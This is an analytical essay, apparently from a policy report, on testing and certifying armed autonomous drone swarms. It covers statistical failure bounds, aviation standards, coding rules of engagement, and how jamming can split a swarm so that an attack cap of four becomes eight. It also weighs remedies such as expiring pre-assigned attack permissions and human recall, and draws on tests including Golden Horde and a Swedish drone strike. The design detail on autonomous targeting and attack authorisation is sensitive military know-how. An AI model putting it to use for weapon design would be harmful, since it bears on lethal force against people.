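A statistical bound applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place. Extending it to other conditions requires an argument that the swarm will behave the same way there, and this argument is often weak.

Swarm size is the clearest case. In simulations by Balázs and colleagues, dangerously close approaches rose much faster than the number of drones. Vásárhelyi writes that enlarging a decentralised swarm is one of the hardest problems in practice, although people often describe such swarms as easy to scale. Large swarms are also hard to simulate in detail. The Northrop Grumman team found that a widely used robot simulator reached its limit at around ten vehicles, so they built their own with simpler physics. Simulations that can handle hundreds of drones therefore tend to be less realistic.

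Location can affect a swarm's performance even when the enemy does nothing. Brown and Adams simulated launching drones in one to six waves in two mock towns. Two waves worked best for one set of buildings in the first town, and three for one launch layout in the second. Another set of buildings in the first town gave a third answer. If the best launch plan can change between parts of the same town, an authority should be cautious about assuming that a failure rate measured on one training ground applies to a city.

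Developers can change a swarm's software faster than they can retest it. During the final OFFSET exercise, the Northrop Grumman team decided to have its drones fly to a common recovery point when their batteries ran low. The team wrote the new behaviour, checked it in simulation within two hours and used it the same day on more than seventy aircraft. Being able to adapt this quickly is a strength, especially in war. But sending seventy drones towards the same point changes the group's behaviour, so strictly speaking, the earlier trials no longer covered the swarm that was flying.

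*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* mentions that vehicles of the same model behaved inconsistently, and that keeping their firmware and calibration up to date was a constant struggle. The swarm that an authority tests may therefore differ slightly from the one that a unit launches a few months later.

Three swarm sizes, four kinds of terrain and two levels of jamming make 24 combinations. Testing each to a bound of 1 per cent would take 7,176 clean flights, or nearly 14 years at ten a week, and the team couldn't change the software in that time. The realistic alternative is to test a few combinations thoroughly, use a model to predict the others, and then check the model on a combination that the team didn't use to build it. If the prediction is accurate there, the authority has some reason to trust the model between the tested points, but much less reason to trust it beyond them,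 for instance at a higher level of jamming than anyone has tried.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Civil aviation manages with far fewer trials than these calculations would require. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Manufacturers instead analyse how each part can fail, test the parts, and calculate how likely several are to fail together.

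Software gets separate treatment because it doesn't wear out. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels by the harm an error could cause. At the strictest level, developers have to trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. The standard requires evidence that the developers built what the requirements describe, but not a measured failure rate.

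A critic who demands thousands of clean swarm flights is therefore asking for evidence that airliner makers don't provide. But the aviation method works because engineers know how an airliner's parts fit together and can show that important failures are independent. In a swarm, the connections between drones change from second to second, and a jammer can affect them all. Every drone's software could meet DO-178C in full, and the swarm could still split in two while each drone did what its requirements describe. The standard would help greatly with the on-board monitors in the third view, because they are small and a single drone can meet their requirements.

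Military airworthiness rules tolerate more risk for aircraft with nobody on board. NATO's code for larger fixed-wing drones uses a figure of about one catastrophic failure per million flight hours for a single aircraft. Fifty drones accumulate fifty flight hours every hour, so a swarm of that size that only just met the figure would have such a failure about once in 20,000 hours of swarm flight. The figure covers only crashes, so a drone that flies correctly but attacks the wrong building doesn't count as an airworthiness failure.

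Newer guidance on autonomy and machine learning includes a British standard on robot ethics, a concept paper from the European aviation safety agency and an American standard for autonomous products. Abeywickrama and colleagues reviewed such documents for AERoS in 2023 and found none that targeted robot swarms.

Civil rules on flying several drones at once mostly regulate the operation rather than the group's behaviour. In the United States, the rules for small drones bar one pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver, which is how light shows get permission. In Europe, operators of such flights generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Either authority can keep spectators at a distance and limit the flight to one place and time. As long as nobody is underneath, it doesn't have to decide whether it understands the swarm. Keeping people clear worked in Sydney,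 where 89 drones fell and no one was hurt.

No authority appears to have publicly certified a decentralised swarm for regular service, let alone for using force, although a secret military approval is possible. Permission for an experimental flight is a much smaller step, and approval of a centrally controlled light show is weak evidence about a swarm whose drones make their own decisions. The lack of civil certification is partly due to weak demand and partly to the amount of testing required. A decentralised swarm has to fly the same mission many times before anyone knows what is typical, because its flights don't repeat exactly as centrally planned ones do.

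### Approval for a narrow use

The civil approach could be adapted for armed swarms. An authority could approve a swarm for one bounded use, such as attacking warships in an area of open sea for no more than twenty minutes, with up to thirty drones running a particular software version. Testing would then cover one combination instead of 24, and 299 clean flights would support a bound of 1 per cent for it. The worst outcomes would also be less serious, because there are few civilians to harm.

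The approval would need conditions that the drones can check in flight, such as "at least six neighbours in radio contact", since each drone can count its own neighbours. If the number falls below six for more than a few seconds, the drone could break off and fly to a safe place. "Light jamming" would not be a suitable condition, because no drone can measure the jamming across the whole area.

An enemy will try to push the swarm out of its approved conditions, so the retreat needs as much testing as the attack, as the flights that drifted 100 metres show. Losing satellite positioning would be an obvious reason to break off, but a drone that has lost it can no longer locate the safe place. The authority would have to find out how far thirty drones drift before they can land or ditch, and add that distance to the boundary. A narrow approval is also of limited use to a commander, because if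 the swarm has to return whenever someone switches on a jammer, much of the military reason for decentralising it disappears.

Approval could widen as evidence accumulates. Abeywickrama and colleagues see a need for standards that go beyond the design stage and allow continuous certification while a system is running. For example, a swarm could enter service with a bound of 1 per cent and have its record updated after each mission. Another 700 missions without a failure would lower the bound to 0.3 per cent. A serious near miss would suspend the approval. A software change would cancel some or all of the credit from earlier missions, depending on what it altered.

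This only works if someone can tell whether a mission went well, but data go missing even in good conditions. The cloakroom cameras lost at least a tenth of the position data in a laboratory, and Balázs and colleagues recovered flight logs from only 97 of their 100 drones. In combat, far more records would be lost, and not at random. If a drone strays over a village and is shot down there, for example, nobody is likely to recover its log. If missing records count as successes, the swarm will seem to have behaved better than it did. An authority could instead count every unexplained loss as a failure, which is fairer to civilians but may make it impossible for a swarm to pass.

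There is also a moral limit to learning from an armed swarm in service, because the first sign of a fault may be that the swarm kills someone, whereas an airline that discovers a fault through a near miss can ground its fleet. In-service data can therefore tighten an upper bound on the failure rate that is already low, but they can't replace the trials needed to lower it.

### Better than a person?

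Whatever bound testing puts on a swarm's failure rate, authorities must still decide what rate is low enough. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has proposed that they certify autonomous weapons of any kind only if tests prove them better than humans at the same task. The proposal is attractive because people also make serious mistakes in war. If crews attacked the wrong target in 5 per cent of missions, a swarm that did so in 1 per cent would be an improvement, even though that rate sounds unacceptable by itself.

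The amount of testing needed depends on how much better the swarm is than the crews. If crews are wrong 5 per cent of the time and the swarm 1 per cent, a little over 200 trials of each would probably be enough to show the difference. If the swarm is wrong 4 per cent of the time, it would take more than 5,000 of each. Systems with a large advantage can therefore meet the standard with much less testing, which is sensible for a weapon that few people yet understand.

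Comparing a machine's performance with that of humans is harder for a swarm than for a single drone. For a task such as telling a tank from a bus, an evaluator can give a crew and a machine the same images. No crew does what fifty drones do when they divide up a valley, so the evaluator has to choose a comparison. It might be fifty separate pilots, one pilot with a single large missile, or an artillery battery, and the swarm could be better than one and worse than another.

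A count of mistakes also would not show how they are distributed. Suppose crews and a swarm each make one wrongful strike per hundred on average. The crews' mistakes are mostly separate, so after the first one a commander can stop and find out what went wrong. The swarm might fly forty-nine perfect missions of fifty strikes each and make all its mistakes on the fiftieth, when a false signal sends twenty-five drones to the same wrong place within a minute. A test of the swarm would therefore have to compare the worst missions as well as the averages, and a few hundred trials provide the least evidence about the worst missions.

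## Whether rules of engagement can be enforced when links fail

A trial can show how often a swarm breaks a rule only if someone has written the rule in a form that software can apply. Critics of certification doubt that rules of engagement can be accurately translated this way, and doubt even more that a swarm will follow them once a jammer has cut its radio links. Supporters of built-in limits answer that drones can follow many rules without links. Each side is right about some rules, depending on what a drone has to know to obey them.

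### Turning an order into software

Rules of engagement differ from one operation to the next, so planners load them into the drones as data before launch. Suppose a commander allows a swarm to attack radar vehicles in a valley until 14:00, no closer than 300 metres to a village and no more than four times. In software, the order becomes a list of conditions that must all be true before a drone attacks:

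- The camera software classifies the object as a radar vehicle with at least 95 per cent confidence.
- The object is inside the boundary.
- The time is before 14:00.
- No village on the stored map is within 300 metres of the object.
- The swarm has made fewer than four attacks.

A drone can check all of these by itself except the last. When messages from the rest of the swarm stop, it has no current count of attacks, but it still has to attack or hold fire. A programmer has to decide in advance what the drone does in that case, and the commander who gave the order may not realise that the case exists.

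Cullen, Karafili and colleagues, in *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, wrote a set of such rules for an unarmed swarm that monitors floods in a country where rebels sometimes attack aircraft. No-fly zones protect the towns. In plain words, their main rules are:

1. A drone accepts tasks from the swarm's lead drone and not from other drones.
2. It also accepts a task from a person in its coalition who is in an emergency.
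3. It doesn't fly a route that crosses a no-fly zone.
4. Drones from one country may cross the zone if coalition personnel are in danger.
5. Drones from another country may cross it only if their operating base gives permission.

The ban on crossing conflicts with both exceptions, so Cullen and colleagues give the more specific rule priority. When a crewed aircraft crashes, the lead drone sends one drone from each country across the zone to search for survivors. One sets off at once, while the other must first get permission from its base. If the link to the base failed, the second drone would stay out, because the ban stands until permission arrives, and two drones with the same task would behave differently. The exception that needs no permission is more robust, but it is also easier to exploit, since an enemy who could fake a distress call might lure a drone over the towns.

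Cullen and colleagues show how to write rules for a swarm, but not whether those rules hold under jamming. They assume that the swarm never loses its leader and that every message arrives, and they don't cover fully decentralised swarms. They do consider a drone that picks up a distress call but can't report it. They suggest a rule requiring the drone to move to where it is more likely to regain contact, although this delays the start of the search.

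Playbooks can apply the same approach to the whole group if software, instead of an operator, starts a play when certain conditions hold. A play might send one weapon to each of two targets. Testers can study a dozen approved plays far more easily than every possible behaviour. The conditions are again the weak point. Suppose a swarm of forty drones has a play that sends them home if fewer than thirty remain. If a jammer splits the swarm in half, each half counts twenty drones and turns back, even though the enemy hasn't shot any down.

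### Rules that resist coding

Rules based on distance, time or vehicle type are fairly easy to code because sensors can measure or classify these things. Proportionality is much harder to code. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Software can help to estimate the harm, and armed forces already use models of blast and building types for this. But no unit converts civilian deaths into military advantage, and the advantage depends on the commander's plan and can change within an hour. For example, destroying a bridge brings a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching it, but perhaps very little once the column has crossed.

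A commander can make the judgement before launch and code it as a rule, such as a ban on attacking any vehicle with people within 50 metres. This is workable, but it fixes the judgement at launch. In a swarm, the value of one attack also depends on the others. If three attacks have already disabled the enemy's air defences, a fourth may gain too little to justify any risk to civilians. A drone that has lost contact can't take the earlier attacks into account.

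The protocol also protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. They may raise their hands, wave a white cloth or drop a rifle, but smoke or darkness may hide these signals from a camera. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, but a person watching the video decided to accept. Engineers could train software to recognise common gestures, although enemy soldiers might then fake them. With a swarm, soldiers may also surrender to one drone while another, out of contact with the first, is already diving towards them. Limiting the swarm to attacks on objects helps but doesn't solve this, since vehicle crews surrender too.

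A commander can still use a swarm where it is unlikely to face judgements such as whether someone is surrendering, for example against uncrewed boats far out at sea. The commander then relies on the choice of location rather than the drones' ability to recognise a surrender.

### The Golden Horde test

The US Air Force tested preloaded rules on 15 December 2020 in Golden Horde, a programme overseen by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). An F-16 released two Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs, which are guided bombs with a seeker that detects satellite-positioning jammers, a radio link to each other and a processor that runs the coordination software. The programme was one of the Air Force's priorities, with a budget request of about $72 million for fiscal 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021).

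The bombs quickly made contact with each other and detected a jammer. Their software checked it against what AFRL calls rules of engagement, a set of constraints that a mission planner had loaded before the flight. The jammer wasn't the highest priority, so the bombs didn't select it and identified two higher-ranked targets. But the bombs carried the wrong software, and the new target locations never reached the navigation system, so both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

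*US Air Force's 'Golden Horde' swarming munitions program to get second chance* (Defense News, 2021) reports that the test met nine of its 13 objectives. Brigadier General Heather Pringle, who commanded the laboratory, said that the navigation software couldn't accept updates from the autonomy processor, so the bombs kept their original flight profile.

The laboratory flew the system twice more, with four bombs in February 2021 and six in May, and reported both flights as successes. In May, the bombs also accepted a new target from a ground station while in flight. The Air Force then moved the programme into a simulation environment called Colosseum, where developers can test software for networked weapons. The modified bomb was a testbed that the Air Force never intended to field.

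The fail-safe is some evidence that a simple default can limit the damage when complicated software fails. But by Pringle's account, the flight profile never changed, and nothing on board detected the fault or selected a safe location in response. The default worked because the fault lay between the choice of targets and the navigation system. If a planner had entered the wrong priorities, the bombs would have jointly selected the wrong targets and flown to them, and the fail-safe location would have made no difference.

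It is also very little evidence. Both bombs had the same wrong software, so this was a common-cause failure and counts as a single trial of the fail-safe. By the formula for trials without a failure, one success is consistent with a fail-safe that fails up to 95 per cent of the time. The location was safe because planners could keep people away from it. In a war, a falling bomb has to land somewhere within minutes, and planners would need to be sure that nobody had moved into the chosen spot since they picked it. Flying home is a better default for a drone with enough battery to do so.

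The part that worked mainly ranked targets, which is different from prohibiting attacks on them. The bombs passed over the jammer because better targets were available. If the jammer had been the only object on the range, a ranking alone would have put it first. Rules of engagement must be able to exclude every target in sight, and this test didn't show whether the bombs would have refrained from attacking if no target qualified.

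AFRL describes such weapons as semi-autonomous because they follow preloaded rules and an approved list of plays. The Pentagon's directive bases the classification on whether an operator selected the targets. The bombs could meet that test in December because planners had chosen the higher-ranking targets before the flight. But The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* (2021) suggests that the technology could let forces launch weapons into a general area without identifying specific targets in advance. Weapons used that way would probably count as autonomous even if they followed preloaded rules.

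### How four engagements become eight

Golden Horde's rules concerned which target to attack. A cap on the swarm's total attacks, like the two-strike cap in the earlier example, is more vulnerable to a broken link. Suppose forty drones are allowed four attacks in total, and each drone broadcasts a message when it attacks.

If a jammer splits the swarm into an eastern and a western group of twenty drones each before the first attack, each group counts only its own four engagements. The total is then eight, even though no drone has broken its rule.

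More groups make the result worse. Five groups of eight drones could make twenty engagements, and ten groups of four could make forty, which would use up the whole swarm if each drone can attack only once. The timing of the split matters too. If it comes after two engagements that everyone has counted, each group has two left and the total is six. For a swarm that splits into groups with enough drones to use up the remaining permission:

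total engagements = engagements before the split + number of groups × engagements still allowed

Message delays can cause a swarm to exceed the cap even without a split. If the count is three and two drones attack within the same second, before either receives the other's message, the total is five. To prevent this, a drone has to reserve an engagement and get confirmation before it attacks, which takes time and a working link.

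Software that treats silence as a loss makes matters worse, because a drone that has lost its radio is just as silent as one that has crashed. The missile maker MBDA told FlightGlobal that when one weapon in a salvo is lost, the others detect this from its silence and redistribute the targets. This is sensible when enemy fire is the most likely cause of silence and the worst mistake is to waste a missile. In the example, though, each group of twenty would treat the other twenty drones as lost and take over their targets.

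### Why better software cannot remove the choice

Computer scientists ran into the same problem with databases that keep copies of their data in several places. Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 that, while its network is divided, such a system cannot guarantee both consistency (every reply reflects the latest change) and availability (every working computer replies to every request). Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved this in 2002.

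The proof applies quite directly to the swarm. Suppose the eastern group makes an engagement and the message to the western group is lost. A western drone then needs the total number of engagements. It has received the same messages as it would have if the eastern group had never attacked, so it cannot work out which happened. It can rely on its own count, which may be wrong, or wait for news from the east, which may not arrive before the mission ends.

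Many commercial systems accept errors and correct them later. A cash machine that has lost its connection may still pay out a small sum, and the bank settles any overdraft afterwards. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes drone software that handles sightings this way. The drone sends its detections to the ground station and other drones when it has a radio link, and stores them when it doesn't. The company calls the result an "eventually consistent operational picture". This design suits a map of sightings, because a late correction is still useful, but not a cap on engagements, because nobody can undo an attack that exceeded the cap once the links come back.

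But a swarm can obey the cap without knowing the exact count, because planners can ensure before launch that the total can't exceed four.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest arrangement is to give four of the forty drones permission to attack once each. The other thirty-six can search and report but can't attack. The swarm then can't attack more than four times, however often it splits.

The drawback is that some permissions may go unused. If the enemy shoots down twenty drones at random, the survivors hold two permissions on average. They have about a 5 per cent chance of holding all four, and the same chance of holding none. The odds are the same if the swarm splits in half at random and all the targets are on one side.

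Drones can pass permissions to one another in flight, as long as the sender deletes its copy before it transmits. If the message is lost, the permission is lost too, which is safer than duplicating it. If the sender kept its copy until it received an acknowledgement, a lost acknowledgement could leave two drones with the same permission. Each permission also needs a serial number, so that a repeated message doesn't create a second permission.

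Another remedy is for drones to hold fire when they lose contact. The strictest version, in which no drone may attack unless it is in contact with all the others, would disarm the whole swarm as soon as the enemy shot down one drone. A more practical version lets a group attack only while it contains more than half of the original 40 drones. No two groups can meet this condition at once. If at least 21 drones also record each engagement before the attack, any later group that is allowed to attack will have the full count, because any two sets of 21 drones out of 40 share at least two drones. However, if the swarm splits into two groups of 20, neither may attack, and if the enemy shoots down 20 drones, the survivors can't attack for the rest of the mission.

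Permission can also expire unless the operator renews it. Drones that receive no signal then stop, whereas drones that would need a recall order carry on. American nuclear bombers followed this principle in the Cold War. Crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue.

An expiry time on permission to attack limits how long a swarm goes on attacking, but it doesn't enforce a cap on the total number of attacks. Suppose permission lasts 60 seconds and a group can attack every 20 seconds. Two groups that lose contact just after a renewal could each attack three times before it expires, making six attacks in total. The operator also can't safely give an expired permission to another drone, because the drone that lost contact may have used it just before it expired.

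| Remedy | Most engagements after an even split | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps its own count | 8 | The cap fails |
| Four permissions assigned before launch | 4 | Permissions may be lost or end up far from the targets |
| Only a group with more than half the drones may attack | 0 | The swarm can't attack after losing half its drones |
| No attacks unless all drones are in contact | 0 | A single loss disarms the swarm |
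| Permission expires after 60 seconds | 6, all in the first minute | The cap can fail briefly, and jamming disarms the swarm |

Permission to attack must still expire, because the list of protected places can change during a mission. Suppose families take shelter in a warehouse ten minutes into the mission, and the commander adds it to the list. A drone that has lost contact won't receive the new list, and an allowance assigned before launch could still permit it to attack the warehouse. If permission lasts five minutes, the drone can act on the old list for at most five minutes.

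It is difficult to choose how long a permission should last. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs a little over four minutes to reach a target five kilometres away, so a 60-second permission would expire on the way. A longer permission lets drones act on older information. The drones should also time the permission with their own clocks, because an enemy could falsify a satellite time signal and make them treat an expired permission as valid.

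Assigned permissions that expire look like the best way to enforce a cap on engagements. The cap holds however many times the swarm splits, provided the software is sound and no enemy has taken over a drone. The commander gives up only some attacks that the rules would have allowed. But planners can't divide up every collective rule this way. If the swarm must assess the damage from each attack before making another, a group without news of the last attack must hold fire.

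### When a person has to step in

One way to avoid a shared count is to have a person approve every attack. According to the software company Auterion in Defense and Munitions, one soldier in Florida assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force for a strike on three targets, while the software handled navigation, formation and final guidance. If the link fails before the soldier gives permission, a drone in such a system should not attack. This enforces a cap well as long as one person keeps the count, but it gives up the ability to attack without a link, which is a large part of what armed forces want from a decentralised swarm.

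A supervisor who only watches and intervenes often can't stop an attack that has already begun, though they may stop the next one. Suppose the picture on the screen is five seconds old, the supervisor takes ten seconds to notice and decide, and the order takes five seconds to spread through the swarm. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 400 metres in those 20 seconds. If it started its final approach closer to the target than that, the order will arrive too late.

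Verbruggen explains why these ten seconds may be optimistic. Supervision is less tiring than direct control, but it makes boredom and lapses of attention more likely. In an emergency, the operator first has to work out what state the system is in. With a swarm, updates may also have to pass through several drones, so they arrive late and out of sync. A display could then show one group where it was two seconds ago and another where it was fifteen seconds ago.

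A recall order has to reach every drone. If each drone has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a transmission, four of the forty will miss it on average. If the order is sent three times and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one drone misses all three transmissions falls to about 4 per cent. But a drone that misses the first transmission because it is behind a hill or near a jammer will probably miss the other two as well, so repeating the order doesn't help much in those cases.

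Even an order that gets through can do harm if it interrupts a swarm that is still settling after the previous command. It can therefore be better to leave the swarm alone for a while than to give it an order immediately, a finding researchers call *neglect benevolence*. Verbruggen gives the example of an operator who keeps ordering a partly fragmented swarm to join up, which can fragment it further.

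In one example, with invented numbers, two groups of drones have flown round opposite sides of a hill. They are 600 metres apart, closing at 20 metres per second, and will be back within their 200-metre radio range in 20 seconds. The operator sees a divided swarm and orders all the drones to gather at the launch site. Only the nearer group receives the order, and it turns away from the other. If the operator had waited 20 seconds, the order could have reached both groups.

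Experiments suggest that people can learn to delay a command to a swarm when waiting gives a better result. In a 2015 study by Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues, volunteers chose when to tell a simulated swarm to change from one formation to another. Giving the command immediately wasn't always the fastest way to reach the new formation. With practice, the volunteers came close to the best timing, and they did better with displays that showed how close the robots were to agreement. The task was much simpler than a battle, and no one was jamming the link.

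Commanders can't always wait, because the 1977 protocol requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Designers should therefore keep the order to hold fire separate from orders to move. A drone can stop attacking without changing its place in the formation, so the operator gains nothing by delaying the order to hold fire, and can take time to decide where the swarm should go next.

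### Drawing the area in advance

An area limit needs neither a supervisor nor a shared count, because each drone can enforce it alone.

A Swedish test in January 2026 used limits of this kind. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. According to a Ukrainian summary of the article, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running Scaleout's software, flew over a test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and launched the drone, and a pilot stood by but didn't intervene.

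The test is good evidence that a small drone can choose and attack a target within limits people set beforehand. It is weak evidence about failed links, because the drone stayed connected throughout and the pilot could have taken over. The test also involved only one drone, so no rule depended on what other drones had done.

Scaleout has published an account of a winter demonstration at Karlskoga in Sweden, but it names a different aircraft and different targets, so it may describe another flight. The software ranks targets with a weighted formula, and planners can adjust the criteria for each mission. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit once it detects the target again with enough confidence.

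This feature is useful when a vehicle drives behind trees, but it complicates engagement rules in two ways. The vehicle that reappears may be a different one of the same type, and it may have crossed the boundary while hidden. The software therefore has to check the target's position as well as the drone's, and do so again just before the attack. It should also allow for the reach of the explosion, since a drone inside its area can still injure someone outside it.

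A target's position is hard to check accurately. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent in estimates from single camera frames. If these are shares of the distance, a 5 per cent error is 50 metres for a target a kilometre away, enough to place it on the wrong side of a boundary. By combining many frames, the software got within one or two metres of the true position. But Scaleout lists drift in satellite positioning among its sources of error, and combining frames can't correct for a false satellite signal that shifts every estimate in the same direction.

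Area limits are probably the most useful rules for a swarm that may lose its links, because they also reduce the harm when other rules fail. If a swarm limited to four attacks made eight, it would break the commander's order, but the four extra attacks would be unlikely to kill civilians if the area contained only enemy warships.

### Reconstructing what happened

After the mission with eight engagements, an investigator who examined the drones one at a time would find no violation, because each group stopped at four. The records have to show what the drones had received as well as what they did. For every attack, a useful log would contain the version of the rules on board, the count the drone used, the last message from each other drone, its own position and the image of the target.

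Even the total can be wrong when the two groups reconnect. If each group has counted four engagements and the software keeps the higher count, it reports a total of four instead of eight, and the breach disappears from the record. Giving every engagement its own serial number and merging the two lists produces the correct total. The groups' clocks also have to agree, because if they differ by two seconds, an investigator can't tell which of two attacks a second apart came first, and so which one exceeded the cap.

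Verbruggen suggests logging every decision for operators to review afterwards. This is easier on a test range. Defense News quotes Pringle as saying that the laboratory had done the forensics on the Golden Horde failure and corrected the fault. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, so it has to send the data before impact. Over a weak link that carries 10,000 bits per second, a 200-byte summary takes about a sixth of a second, while a 50-kilobyte image takes 40 seconds. The summary will often get through without the image, which operators would need to tell whether the target was a radar vehicle or a bus.

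Drones can store copies of their neighbours' records, as Scaleout's software does with detections. This protects the evidence if the enemy shoots down a few drones at random. If one group is cut off and then destroyed, its records are lost too, and the surviving group's log may show only four lawful engagements.
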